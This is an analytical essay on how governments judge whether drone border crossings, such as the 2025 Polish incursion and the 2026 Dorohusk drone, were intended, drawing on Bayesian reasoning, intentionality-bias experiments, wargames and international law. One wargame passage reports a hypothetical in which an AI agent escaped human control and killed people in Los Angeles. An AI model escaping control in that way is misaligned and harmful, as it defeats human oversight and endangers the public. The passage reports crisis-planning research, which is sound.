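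The Ukrainian drones that strayed into the Baltic states in 2026 are a useful comparison because Ukraine had no evident wish to send them there. The 39 that entered Estonia did so on only 12 days, so drones do stray in groups, which supports the idea of a common cause. But they averaged only about three on each of those days, which doesn't show that a common cause can divert 19 at once.

The prior odds of deliberate action are harder to check. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026), which has no sympathy for Moscow, warns against seeing a Kremlin plan behind every event, because many are coincidences. That is a reason to set the odds low. OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, says Russia had already tested its neighbours' airspace repeatedly, which would raise the odds. But if those earlier incidents were not proven to be tests, using them to set the prior odds assumes part of what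 has to be shown.

### Clues that share a cause

Sikorski's other clues can be combined with the numbers by multiplying likelihood ratios only if the clues are independent of one another under each explanation, and here they probably aren't. Suppose they were, and that the seven-hour duration was five times as probable under a deliberate raid, the lack of warheads ten times and the single launch site five times. Together with the numbers, this would give a likelihood ratio of 20,000, and prior odds of 1 to 200 would become 100 to 1 for intent.

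The length of the attack explains the duration. If Russia sends drones in waves all night past a jammer that runs all night, drones will stray for hours.

The lack of warheads may have the same cause. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, cited a Russian specialist who said that the armed drones had antennas able to overcome Ukrainian interference, while the decoys had cheaper equipment. If half the drones in the attack were decoys and both types strayed equally often, the chance that all 19 strays would be decoys is 1 in 524,288. If only decoys stray, it is nearly certain. The source is Russian, but Ukraine has captured enough drones of both types to test the claim. It is also not quite certain that every drone was unarmed. Rzeczpospolita reports that most were, and that nobody has disclosed what the ones NATO shot down were carrying.

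Sikorski's claim of a single launch site conflicts with the later investigation, which concluded from the flight paths that the drones took off from mobile platforms in three Russian regions and in occupied Ukraine. Even if Sikorski was right, drones that one crew programmed and launched together would be especially likely to go wrong together.

### Recklessness as a third explanation

Comparing only accident with intent leaves out the possibility that Russian planners knew drones might end up in Poland and launched them anyway. Suppose reckless planners send poorly protected decoys close to the border, where they meet strong interference on one night in ten. The probability of 19 or more strays is then about 6%. With invented prior weights that keep the odds of intent at 1 to 200, the result is:

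| Explanation | Prior weight | Chance of 19 or more drones | Weight × chance | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 13% |
| Reckless | 40 | 6.2% | 2.5 | 62% |
| Accidental | 160 | 0.62% | 1.0 | 25% |

The probability of intent falls from 29% to 13% because recklessness explains much of the evidence that an innocent accident explains badly. If intent is given a weight of 10 instead of 1, the probabilities are 59% for intent, 29% for recklessness and 12% for an accident.

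There is good evidence that Russia knew of some risk. Single drones had entered Poland since the start of the full-scale war, and the drone that entered Romania on 13 September was the eleventh such case there, according to Liang. NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, called the Polish incursion "absolutely reckless" whether or not it was intentional. The Western official who leaned towards an accident also thought the Kremlin had become more willing to take risks. But planners who had seen only one or two drones stray at a time may have accepted only the risk of a much smaller incursion.

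Russia could apparently have reduced the risk. General Kaupo Rosin, the head of Estonia's foreign intelligence service, later said that Russia had adjusted its drone routes over Ukraine to minimise it, according to Defence24's *Estonian intelligence*. A government would move its routes after either an embarrassing mistake or a probe that provoked too strong a reaction, so the change does not help to separate accident from intent. But if the change was easy, Russia had earlier chosen to accept the danger, or at least failed to think about it.

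### An adversary who imitates accidents

A state that wants to test its neighbour without consequences will try to make the test look like a mistake. Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Downplays Drone Incursion on Poland* suggests that Russia did this in September 2025. Bendett described the possibility as "intentional to make it look unintentional".

A clue is weaker when raiders imitate it, because it then becomes common in both accidents and raids. Suppose 60% of accidents come with a warning, but only 6% of undisguised raids do. A warning is then ten times as probable in an accident as in an undisguised raid. If raiders who want deniability arrange a warning half the time, a warning is only 1.2 times as probable in an accident as in one of their raids. If half of all raiders do this, 28% of raids come with a warning. A warning is then about 2.1 times as probable in an accident as in a raid,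 so it still supports an accident, but much less strongly than it would without imitation.

If a deliberate raid can be made to look like an accident, looking accidental becomes weaker evidence of an accident, but it does not become evidence of intent. Bendett said that many people in NATO thought the incursion was probably intentional precisely because 20 stray drones out of 800 would look like an acceptable margin of error. By Bayes' rule, looking like an accident supports intent only if deliberate raids look accidental more often than real accidents do. That might happen if a planner overdid the disguise, for example by apologizing before the drones arrived. Otherwise, even a perfect imitation only brings the likelihood ratio to 1, which leaves the prior odds unchanged. A history of disguised operations can justify higher prior odds, but it must be counted only once, in the prior, and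 not again with each clue.

Disguising a raid as an accident also limits what it can do. The planner has to leave out the warheads, keep the number of drones believable and launch during a real attack, preferably when Ukrainian jamming is heavy. A raid meant to destroy something would hardly be worthwhile under those limits. A test of air defences would be, because the defenders have to respond with their radars and fighters before anyone knows whether the drones are armed. So the missing warheads and the cover of a large attack, though good evidence against a strike, are weak evidence against a test.

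The clues hardest to fake are those the planner can't control, such as the wind or other countries' records of jamming. If nobody had detected interference on the night the drones crossed, the claim that jamming diverted them would be doubtful, whatever Belarus had said.

### Why repetition changes the inference

If a second night like 9 September occurs, and nights of strong interference are independent of each other, its likelihood ratio is also 80. The combined ratio of 6,400 raises the prior odds of intent from 1 to 200 to 32 to 1, or 97%. But the nights may share a cause, as the drones did. If Ukraine has installed a powerful jammer near Lviv and leaves it running, perhaps half of all later attacks will send a large group of drones into Poland. The second night is then about as likely whether the first was an accident or a raid, so the probability of intent stays at 29%.

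Repetition still makes innocence harder to defend, because the operator now knows that the drones can stray. A planner might plead ignorance the first time 19 drones cross a border, but one who sends the same decoys along the same route a week later has accepted the risk, even if the first crossing was an accident. Repetition can therefore rule out an innocent accident, but it does little to show whether a crossing was reckless or deliberate.

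To separate those two, analysts need to compare many nights, including those when nothing crossed. Accidental and reckless crossings should be more common when Russia launches more drones near the border, when interference is strong and when the wind blows towards Poland. Deliberate ones should follow political events or gaps in Polish defences. A planner can convincingly make one crossing look like an accident, but to keep this up for a year, the planner would have to match the expected frequency of accidents and send drones across only when an accident was likely anyway.

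### The drone near Dorohusk

The number of drones is little help in judging whether the single drone that entered Poland near the border village of Dorohusk on 23 November 2026 was sent deliberately. In an attack by 400 drones, at least one would stray on 87% of nights at the invented 0.5% rate, and on 18% of nights at a more realistic tenth of that rate. A drone's presence in Poland is therefore 1.2 to 5.5 times as probable if somebody sent it there as it is if drones only stray by accident. For the 19 drones of 2025, the figure was 80 times.

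Sources close to the defence ministry told the Polish Press Agency that the drone carried cameras and was most probably on reconnaissance, according to Nasz Dziennik's *W polską przestrzeń na kilka minut wleciał rosyjski dron* (2026). That suggests a likely mission but doesn't show where the drone was meant to carry it out. Russia had reason to photograph the results of that night's attack on western Ukraine, and Russian strikes come very close to this part of the border. A week later, according to 24 Канал, a drone hit a target seven kilometres from the Polish border, near Dorohusk, without crossing it.

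The track is better evidence. Flying about 20 kilometres in and back out within eight or nine minutes requires an average speed of about 280 kilometres per hour, so the drone had little time to wander unless it could fly much faster. The track fits a planned look across the border and doesn't resemble those of the lost drones of 2025, which flew on until they fell. But an operator who noticed a mistake and turned the drone around would produce the same track, as would an autopilot that regained its satellite fix.

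The deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, also doubted that the timing was a coincidence. YAC News' *Russian drone crossed into Poland deliberately, Zalewski says* (2026) reports that NATO ambassadors had met that afternoon to discuss the three missiles that fell in Poland on 20 November, and that the alliance's commander had ordered an early-warning aircraft to Poland. A Russian commander might well have wanted to see what had changed. But after the missiles, almost any night that week would have followed some meeting or deployment, so the timing is only modest evidence of intent.

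Suppose the track is three times as probable if the crossing was deliberate as if it was accidental, and the timing is twice as probable. Combining these with the evidence from the drone's presence gives a likelihood ratio between about 7 and 33. With prior odds of 1 to 20, the probability of intent is then between 26% and 62%. If the missiles three days earlier were deliberate, they might justify higher prior odds, but their intent was also disputed.

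The YAC News headline stated as fact that Russia had deliberately flown the drone into Poland, but the ministry only assumed this, as Костенко also reported. Without a wreck, better evidence would have to come from the full radar track, which Poland has not published, or from records of interference along the border that night. The case for a planned flight would be much stronger if nearby receivers were working normally while the drone flew in, turned and flew out.

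## How people judge intent when the facts are thin

Officials usually form an opinion from a track on a map and their memory of what the other government did last time, and seldom calculate likelihood ratios. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that such opinions tend to err towards seeing a plan. In a line quoted on Yuqi's wiki, he wrote that people commonly see others' behaviour as "more centralized, planned and coordinated than it is". He attributed this to a drive to fit complex and unrelated events into a coherent pattern. Officials also know how muddled their own government is, but see only what a foreign one says and does.

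Jervis had proposed the idea in a 1968 article, where he also hypothesised that decision-makers see other states as more hostile than they are, according to notes on adambrown.info. The book adds that governments overestimate the part they play in other countries' policies, according to the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study aid for an American military strategy school. Someone with all these habits who saw a drone over Poland would assume that Moscow had sent it and that the decision was about Poland, even on a night when Russia launched hundreds of drones at Ukraine.

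*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) recounts how Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without authorisation from Moscow during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which nearly led to American strikes on air-defence sites there. The Soviet controllers who took Korean Air Lines flight 007 for a spy plane also saw intent where there was none. These examples don't show how common the error is, because historians write more about crises in which somebody misread a rival than about the many days when somebody read one correctly or let the matter go.

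### Experiments on ambiguous acts

Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, proposed that people judge every action to be intentional by default, and called this the intentionality bias. She used sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe arson or an accident. In one experiment, people who had to answer quickly judged more of the sentences intentional than people who had more time. In another, people described what each sentence brought to mind, without being reminded that it might be an accident, and gave more intentional readings, even for "She broke the vase".

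In Rosset's third experiment, one group judged whether 12 sentences described intentional acts, while another judged whether the acts were pleasant. The people judging intention later remembered more of the unintentional sentences, which Rosset took as a sign that calling something an accident requires extra mental work. If that is right, a duty officer with five minutes to decide would probably see intent more often than an analyst with a week.

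The evidence on haste is mixed, however. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012) repeated the comparison in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones* and found that time pressure made no difference. Their participants also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions, the opposite of what Rosset's account predicts.

The general tendency to assume intent has held up better. In *Intention Seekers*, Brotherton and French (2015) gave students 12 of Rosset's most ambiguous sentences. The 86 students in the final analysis read an average of 7.5 of them as intentional. Stronger belief in conspiracy theories correlated weakly (0.22) with more intentional readings. However, these sentences have no right answer. "He set the house on fire" sounds like arson in ordinary English, so reading it that way may reflect knowledge of the language rather than a bias towards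 assuming intent.

In *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024) showed participants a video of a finger pressing a key. They told participants that the person sometimes pressed the key and that a mechanism sometimes pulled the finger down. In fact, everyone watched the same involuntary movement 24 times. In the laboratory, 42 people called it intentional 62.5% of the time, and 323 people online did so 61% of the time. Some participants had to remember six digits while they watched, which should have made it harder to correct a first impression. Online, they chose "intentional" 63% of the time, compared with 59% for people with nothing to remember, but this difference could be due to chance.

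Because participants expected both kinds of movement, a person with no idea would have guessed "intentional" about half the time. The bias is therefore 11 or 12 percentage points, which is real but modest. The more serious problem is that such a judgement is weak evidence. If the online participants recognised a genuine key press 80% of the time (an invented figure), the answer "intentional" would be only 80/61, or 1.3, times as probable after a deliberate movement as after an involuntary one. By Bayes' rule, that would raise a 20% probability of intent to 25%. An officer's impression that a drone's track "looked deliberate" may be stronger evidence, but nobody can know until such officers have judged tracks whose causes are established.

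The cues people rely on can also mislead them. In another experiment with a finger attached to a pulling device, Tidoni found that participants judged intent from the timing and speed of the movement and the posture of the hand. They saw more intent when the finger's posture suited the apparent goal. Similarly, a drone flying straight towards an oil terminal looks aimed at it, but a drone with a spoofed autopilot can also fly straight without a particular target.

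Wording also affects judgments of intent. *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* (Monroe, Reeder and James, 2015) reports five studies in which people saw concrete acts as intentional whatever they learned about the person's state of mind, but considered the context when judging more abstract descriptions of behaviour. Someone might therefore readily accept that "Russia flew a drone into Poland" describes an intentional act, but want more evidence before accepting that "Russia tested NATO". A headline containing the first statement risks leading readers to assume the second.

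People tend to call a harmful side effect intentional if the person who caused it knew it would happen, but they are less likely to say the same of a beneficial one. Philosophers disagree about whether this reflects how people understand intention or only their desire to express blame. Either way, a politician who calls a crossing deliberate may mean only that it was reckless.

### Reading intent into machines

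People attribute intentions to objects too. Brotherton and French cite earlier research in which people saw human-like intentions in flat shapes moving around a screen. Experiments have also found that people give largely similar ratings of intent when a person and a humanoid robot behave the same way. But saying that a robot "wants" to reach a door may just be a convenient way to predict where it will go. When Brotherton and French asked 83 students outright in a questionnaire how far animals and objects have human-like qualities, such as whether a television experiences emotions, the average score was only 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 10.

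After a border crossing, the harmful mistake is probably to attribute the machine's apparent purpose to its government. If a damaged drone swerves towards a city, many people may conclude that somebody in Moscow chose to send it there, though few will think the drone itself had a motive.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg used wargames to study what happens after one state attacks another's aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each acting as an American military planning cell. Half of the participants had worked in air defence or drone operations. Each team had 30 minutes to respond after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams lost a Predator drone, and three lost a crewed aircraft and all four people aboard. The scenario was otherwise identical.

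All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams favouring strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew. Players who lost a drone joked about burying the survivors and sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams still worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks, so they proposed protests, sanctions, fighter escorts or shows of force.

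Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they wanted a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. Russia's behaviour in 2015 fits this pattern. It publicly ignored Turkey's destruction of a stray Russian drone in October, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the following month.

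These players knew that Katunia had fired on purpose, so they didn't have to judge intent. They also owned the lost aircraft, whereas a government facing an intruder has to decide whether to fire. The lesson for that government is that shooting down a harmless drone by mistake is less likely to provoke retaliation than shooting down a crewed aircraft. Mistaking an accident for an attack therefore does less harm when the intruder is a drone, so the government can justify firing with less certainty about intent.

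Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports Lin-Greenberg's argument that leaders start confrontations more readily when they risk no personnel, which makes conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. Governments might therefore be right to suspect a deliberate probe sooner when the intruder is a drone than when it is a crewed aircraft. But drones may also stray more often, since nobody is aboard to see where they are, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

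### When the players don't understand the machine

In 2020, RAND, an American research organisation, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which includes a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia. Both sides relied heavily on AI and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, describes the moves:

1. The United States and Japan held an exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China simply watched.
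2. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side was bewildered and saw no point in it, and the blockade failed.
3. China moved to unrestricted submarine warfare, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was among the losses. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines.
4. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
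5. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew after taking casualties.

The American players could find no plan behind the blockade, whereas Jervis described people seeing more planning than there is. An observer who can't explain a move may ignore a real threat or invent a motive later. Players also used autonomy settings to signal resolve, according to RAND, but an opponent may have trouble seeing how a ship's software is set, let alone what the setting is supposed to mean.

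The game also suggests that the restraint shown by Lin-Greenberg's teams has limits. Each attack on an uncrewed ship or aircraft may have seemed minor, but the exchange ended in deaths on both sides. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if drone losses mount. RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. This was one game, so different players might have reached a different outcome.

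In a later set of RAND exercises, players had to respond to a cyberattack before they knew who had launched it. The attack, on vehicles, robots and infrastructure, had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the scenario, with 50 participants in all, including current and former American officials. Participants said that an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for moves to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. But if an AI agent had escaped human control, they would need China's help quickly, and they couldn't prepare for both possibilities at once.

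Participants wanted a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack, and looked for measures that would make sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. They also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. This source of error differs from the intentionality bias because a minister can think an accident is more likely and still respond as if to an attack, for fear of what might come next.

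### How far the results carry over

Many participants in the psychology studies were students, and none was judging a foreign government. They saw a sentence or a three-second video, with no radar track or intercepted call to check and no colleague to challenge them. Officials with intelligence reports might correct a first impression, or they might pick out the reports that support it. The 61% rate for a finger on a key is therefore weak evidence of how often a defence ministry will mistake a stray drone for a probe.

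Using experienced players solves only part of this problem. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks critique of wargaming methods, points out that games usually have few runs and that players are strongly inclined to act. Real governments can wait, as Russia did in October 2015. Players also know that nobody will die if they are wrong. Differences between groups in the same game are more trustworthy than the overall level of aggression, because both groups face the same artificial conditions. Lin-Greenberg's comparison between drones and crews is therefore more likely to hold in a real crisis than his finding that every team that lost a crew wanted a strike.

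The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game closer to the problem of judging a crossing. In the game, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and players had to decide from incomplete information whether it was a civilian project or a military encroachment. ChatGPT played Russia. Researchers could use a game like this to record the reasons the model gave for each move and score the players' guesses against them, which is rarely possible with a real adversary.

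### When suspicion is reasonable

A government can suspect a rival more than a friend without being biased. Jervis accepted that people can reasonably fit new information to a well-grounded belief, which he called rational consistency. In the earlier example, a clue turned odds of 1 to 4 into a 43% probability of intent. Those starting odds might suit a neighbour with a proven record of deniable operations. For a neighbour with no history of probing, an analyst might start at 1 to 20, and the same clue would raise the probability to only 13%.

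Suspicion becomes unreasonable when no evidence could reduce it. An official might treat a warning from the other side as a disguise and silence as a sign of guilt. But a warning and silence can't both raise the probability of intent, because the probability beforehand must be an average of the probabilities after each. If it starts at 20% and a warning would raise it, silence must lower it. Asking officials in advance how they would interpret each would expose this error.

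The other side's record of hostile acts also needs checking. In a later article summarised on adambrown.info, Jervis described how states underestimate how threatening their own actions look, then treat the other side's reaction as proof of aggression. A list of hostile acts compiled this way partly reflects the effects of earlier suspicion, so proven cases are a better basis for judging intent.

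North Korea blamed the South Korean state for the drone of January 2026. Civilians turned out to have launched it, but after the flights over Pyongyang in 2024, North Korea had reason to suspect another government operation.

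## What international law makes depend on intent

A government that can't prove a crossing was deliberate still has a legal complaint, because the basic rule against entering another country's airspace also covers accidents. Intent matters more for the more serious charges that the crossing was a use of force or an armed attack. An armed attack would allow the victim to fight back.

### Entry without permission

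In *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1986), known as the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice ruled on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. The court, which settles disputes between states for the United Nations, found that flying over a country without permission directly infringes its sovereignty. It added no condition about the purpose of the flight.

Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, bars anyone from flying a pilotless aircraft over a member state without that state's special authorisation. Most of the treaty applies only to civil aircraft, so Article 8 fits a survey company's drone better than a Russian Geran. But Article 3 bars military aircraft from flying over another member state without permission, as does customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. Just Security's analysis of the drones that reached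 Latvia points out that a violation of sovereignty does not require intent. Deliberate, reckless, accidental and induced crossings can therefore all breach the rule.

### Responsibility and its excuses

A state is responsible when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its obligations. The Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001, are the standard statement of these principles. Intent matters only if it is part of the particular obligation. Otherwise, as the Commission wrote in a line that Just Security quotes, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention".

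The conduct of soldiers and officials counts as the state's own even when they exceed their orders. If a colonel sends a drone over the border without telling the minister, the state is responsible, and nobody has to work out whether the colonel or the government intended the flight. A state isn't normally responsible for what private people do unless it directs or controls them. South Korea would not be responsible for the flights over Kaesong just because South Koreans launched the drones, but it might be if intelligence officers had helped in an official capacity.

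A state also has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate another country's rights. This duty depends on what the state knew rather than what it intended. Lithuania would have to show that Belarus knew about the smugglers' balloon launches and failed to take reasonable steps against them, but not that Belarus wanted the balloons to close Vilnius airport.

A state that has broken a rule may still have an excuse, such as force majeure, which China pleaded for its balloon in 2023. This defence requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible, not just difficult, to comply. It fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or together with other causes, or if the state accepted the risk. The International Law Commission's commentary also excludes situations that a state brought about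 through neglect, even if the harm itself was accidental.

These conditions defeat the plea for reckless crossings and for many accidental ones. If an operator types in the wrong waypoint, no outside force made it impossible to stay on the right side of the border. The Chinese balloon's crew could not control the wind, but somebody chose to launch a craft that mostly drifts with it. China accepted the risk if the crew saw a forecast of the cold front and launched anyway, but its plea was much stronger if the weather was unforeseeable.

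Distress, a narrower defence, covers a person who has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care, such as a pilot who lands in a foreign country with a failing engine. It does not apply if the state invoking it caused the emergency or if the act is likely to create an equal or greater danger. A drone has nobody aboard to save, so its owner can rarely use this defence. Even when an excuse succeeds, the state may still have to compensate for material loss.

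### Can unintended harm be a use of force?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force "against the territorial integrity or political independence" of another state. States owe this duty to the whole international community, so a breach is more serious than an ordinary violation of airspace.

Lawyers disagree about how much harm counts as force. Just Security considers the damage to the Latvian oil tanks and the Estonian power station chimney sufficient, and leans towards counting the entry of armed drones as force even when they do no damage. Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that entry alone may be an unlawful threat but is not force, because the prohibition is about harmful effects. Reconnaissance flights have generally counted only as violations of sovereignty.

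Suppose the harm is serious enough but nobody meant to cause it. In June 2026, after the strike on Galați, the international lawyers Tsvetelina van Benthem and Michael Schmitt examined this problem in Just Security's *Drones Over Europe*. They followed the usual steps for interpreting a treaty:

1. The wording of Article 2(4) does not mention intent. But the word "against" suggests that a state directs force at somebody, and "in their international relations" suggests deliberate dealings between states.
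2. Elsewhere the Charter refers to "armed attack" and "aggression", and when states negotiated a definition of aggression, their delegates wanted to keep accidents out. However, these are graver categories, which might require intent even if force in general does not.
3. The Charter's purpose was to prevent another world war, and its drafters had deliberate invasions in mind.
4. The practice of states since then is inconsistent. Governments have condemned some unintended uses of force as breaches of Article 2(4) and not others. No state had accused Russia of a use of force over Galați when the article appeared. But governments may keep quiet to calm a crisis or protect an ally, so their silence is weak evidence of what they think the law is.

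Van Benthem and Schmitt conclude that the law is unclear, although they lean towards requiring some mental element. They leave open whether recklessness or negligence would be enough. One worry is that a test based on foreseeable risk might be too broad. Russia and Ukraine both know that Ukrainian jamming can divert Russian drones into other countries. Under such a test, Ukraine might be using force against its neighbours whenever it switched on a jammer or fired air-defence missiles near a border to protect its own cities.

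Schmitt went further in the earlier Just Security article on Latvia, written with K. Klonowska. They thought it reasonable to treat a state as using force "against" its neighbours if it knew, or should have known, that its jamming was likely to send armed drones their way, but took no precautions and gave no warning. On that view, a reckless crossing could be a use of force.

Other scholars give firmer answers. Van Benthem and Schmitt cite Christian Henderson, who considers intent essential, and Erin Pobjie, who reads the text as requiring an intended action but as neither requiring nor excluding an intended effect. Marko Milanovic and Russell Buchan think that no intent is needed. Buchan also separates three things that people can mean by intent, and they lead to different results:

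| View | What the state must have intended | A strike on one country goes astray and hits another | A spy drone crashes onto a house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific intent | To hit that particular target | Not a use of force against the country hit | Not a use of force |
| Hostile intent | To use force against that particular country | Not a use of force against the country hit | Not a use of force |
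| General intent | To use force against somebody | A use of force | Not a use of force |
| No intent needed | Nothing, but the state must have caused the harm | A use of force, if the harm was foreseeable | A use of force, if the harm was foreseeable |

According to Buchan, most scholars who have considered the question think a breach of Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires hostile intent. They point to May 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of outdated maps. China protested that the United States had violated its sovereignty and diplomatic law, but did not expressly allege a breach of Article 2(4). Buchan replies that China called the bombing an attack and a breach of international law "whether deliberate or not", while Russia and Iraq said it violated the UN Charter. This gives Buchan some support, but diplomatic law separately protects embassies,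 so China could call the bombing illegal without taking a view on Article 2(4).

Buchan argues on practical grounds that if intent were required, a state could deploy an unreliable autonomous weapon and escape responsibility for using force when the weapon hit the wrong country. Victims would also struggle to prove what a foreign government intended. This gap would be limited, because the victim could still complain of a violated border and claim compensation without proving intent, though it could not establish the more serious charge of using force.

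The two sides also disagree about how to read Australia's statement that assessing a cyber operation involves considering its "intended or reasonably expected" consequences. Van Benthem and Schmitt think this may show that some states accept a lower degree of fault, such as recklessness. Buchan treats the phrase as a test of causation, which asks whether a reasonable state would have foreseen the harm in the ordinary course of events. A state that took every reasonable precaution would not be negligent, but under Buchan's test it would still be responsible if the harm remained foreseeable.

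Foreseeability is hard to judge when a state launches drones in bulk. In the earlier example of an attack by 400 drones, any one drone will almost certainly stay on course, but at least one will probably stray. A lawyer might call the crossing a freak accident if they consider only the drone that strayed, but would call it expected if they consider the whole attack. Considering the whole attack seems better, because the commander decides to launch all 400 drones.

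### When is a crossing an armed attack?

A state that suffers an armed attack has a right to defend itself under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which can include striking back on the attacker's territory. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, but the United States applies it to any unlawful use of force.

The Nicaragua judgment also discusses border crossings. The United States had defended its actions partly as help for Nicaragua's neighbours, and the Court accepted that Nicaragua was responsible for certain incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica between 1982 and 1984. But the Court had very little information about "the circumstances of these incursions or their possible motivations", which made it difficult to decide whether they were an armed attack. This implies that the reason for a crossing can matter,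 but it is weak authority for a rule because the judges never said which motives would count and rejected the American defence on other grounds.

One of those grounds was that Honduras and Costa Rica, the supposed victims, had not acted as if they were under armed attack or asked the United States to defend them. Statements made in the first days after a crossing may therefore have legal weight. If an ally had struck Russia after the Galați incident and claimed to be defending Romania, Russia could have quoted the Romanian general who said on the day of the incident that it was not an attack on the country.

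The Court came closer to requiring aim in the Oil Platforms case. In October 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a US-flagged tanker in Kuwaiti waters. The United States blamed Iran and destroyed Iranian oil platforms. It attacked more platforms in April 1988, after a mine damaged the American warship Samuel B. Roberts. The International Court of Justice (2003) rejected the American claim of self-defence.

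The first reason the United States lost was lack of proof. It had to show that Iran had fired the missile, and the judges did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq was more likely responsible. American forces had recovered no fragments, the satellite pictures were unclear, and a Kuwaiti officer who had seen a missile pass overhead testified ten years later. The judges gave little weight to the many publications that blamed Iran, since such reports may all come from one source. They found the evidence on the mine stronger, because other mines in the area had serial numbers matching known Iranian ones. But they still called it "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because both sides in the war were laying mines. By this standard, a government that wants to retaliate for a drone strike would need more evidence than a Russian-made engine and press reports.

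The judges then assumed that Iran was behind all the incidents and still found no armed attack. They reasoned that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away "could not have been aimed at the specific vessel" and could only have been programmed to hit something in Kuwaiti waters. They also found no proof that the mine that struck another ship, the Bridgeton, was laid with the specific intention of harming that ship or other American vessels.

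If this is a general test, a drone aimed at Ukraine that falls in Romania is not an armed attack on Romania. Some scholars criticise the passage and prefer an objective test. They have a point, because a state that mines a busy shipping lane without caring whose ships it sinks would not be making an armed attack, simply because it had no particular victim in mind. The Court also left some room for a broader reading. It did not rule out that mining a single warship could justify self-defence, and in that part of its reasoning it relied mainly on the weakness of the evidence that Iran had laid the mine.

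### When the defender is mistaken

In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard, because its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking military aircraft. The crew intended to use force against an Iranian aircraft, so even scholars who require hostile intent could count the shooting as a use of force. It is harder to say whether an honest but false belief in an attack can support a claim of self-defence.

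Oil Platforms suggests that an honest mistake can't justify force used in self-defence. The United States argued that a government acting in good faith deserves some latitude in judging what its security requires. The International Court of Justice replied that the requirement of necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective, leaving no room for any 'measure of discretion'". But the case did not involve a crew with minutes to identify an aircraft, so the passage doesn't settle that situation. Iran sued the United States over the shooting down of flight 655. According to Buchan, it argued that a mistaken identification would have been grossly negligent and would not have made the shooting any less unlawful. The two countries settled in 1996, before the Court could rule.

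In January 2020, Iran's air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 near Tehran. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* proposes strict liability for such mistakes. This would compensate victims and encourage care, but it would also make a state responsible for a decision that was sensible on the evidence it had, though responsibility need not imply blame.

A government that destroys an uncrewed intruder over its own territory faces less legal risk, because it doesn't have to claim that it was attacked. Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention may be an obstacle. Adopted in 1984 after the shootdown of Korean Air Lines flight 007, it requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It is unclear whether this protects a civilian drone, since the drafters were mainly concerned with the people on board.

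### When jamming diverts someone else's weapon

When one state's interference sends another state's drone across a border, at least two states may be responsible. Just Security regards it as irrefutable that Russia violated the Baltic states' sovereignty when Ukrainian drones entered them. Russian forces almost certainly operated the transmitters, and the drones would not have crossed without the interference. A violation requires neither intent nor foresight, and it makes no difference that the drones were Ukrainian.

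"Irrefutable" is too strong, because the conclusion depends on showing that interference caused each crossing. That is likely for several crossings but not established for all. The law of armed conflict is also unsettled here, as Coca-Constantinescu noted of the explosion at Constanța.

If Russia did cause a crossing, it would have trouble finding an excuse. It can't plead force majeure for the effects of transmitters it switched on itself. Necessity can excuse a state that had no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, but not if the state contributed to that danger. Ukraine was attacking Russian ports because Russia had invaded Ukraine.

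Ukraine may also be responsible. Under the ordinary test of factual causation, an act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, and Buchan notes that several states can meet this test at once. Ukraine meets it because the drone could not have hit Latvia if Ukraine had not launched it. Ukraine has a better claim to force majeure than Russia, since it does not control a hostile transmitter. But that claim was weaker in May 2026 than in March, when stray drones were still rare in the Baltic states, because by May Ukraine knew what could happen on those routes. If Ukraine deliberately flew the drones close to the border, as a Swedish military source alleged, it accepted much of the risk.

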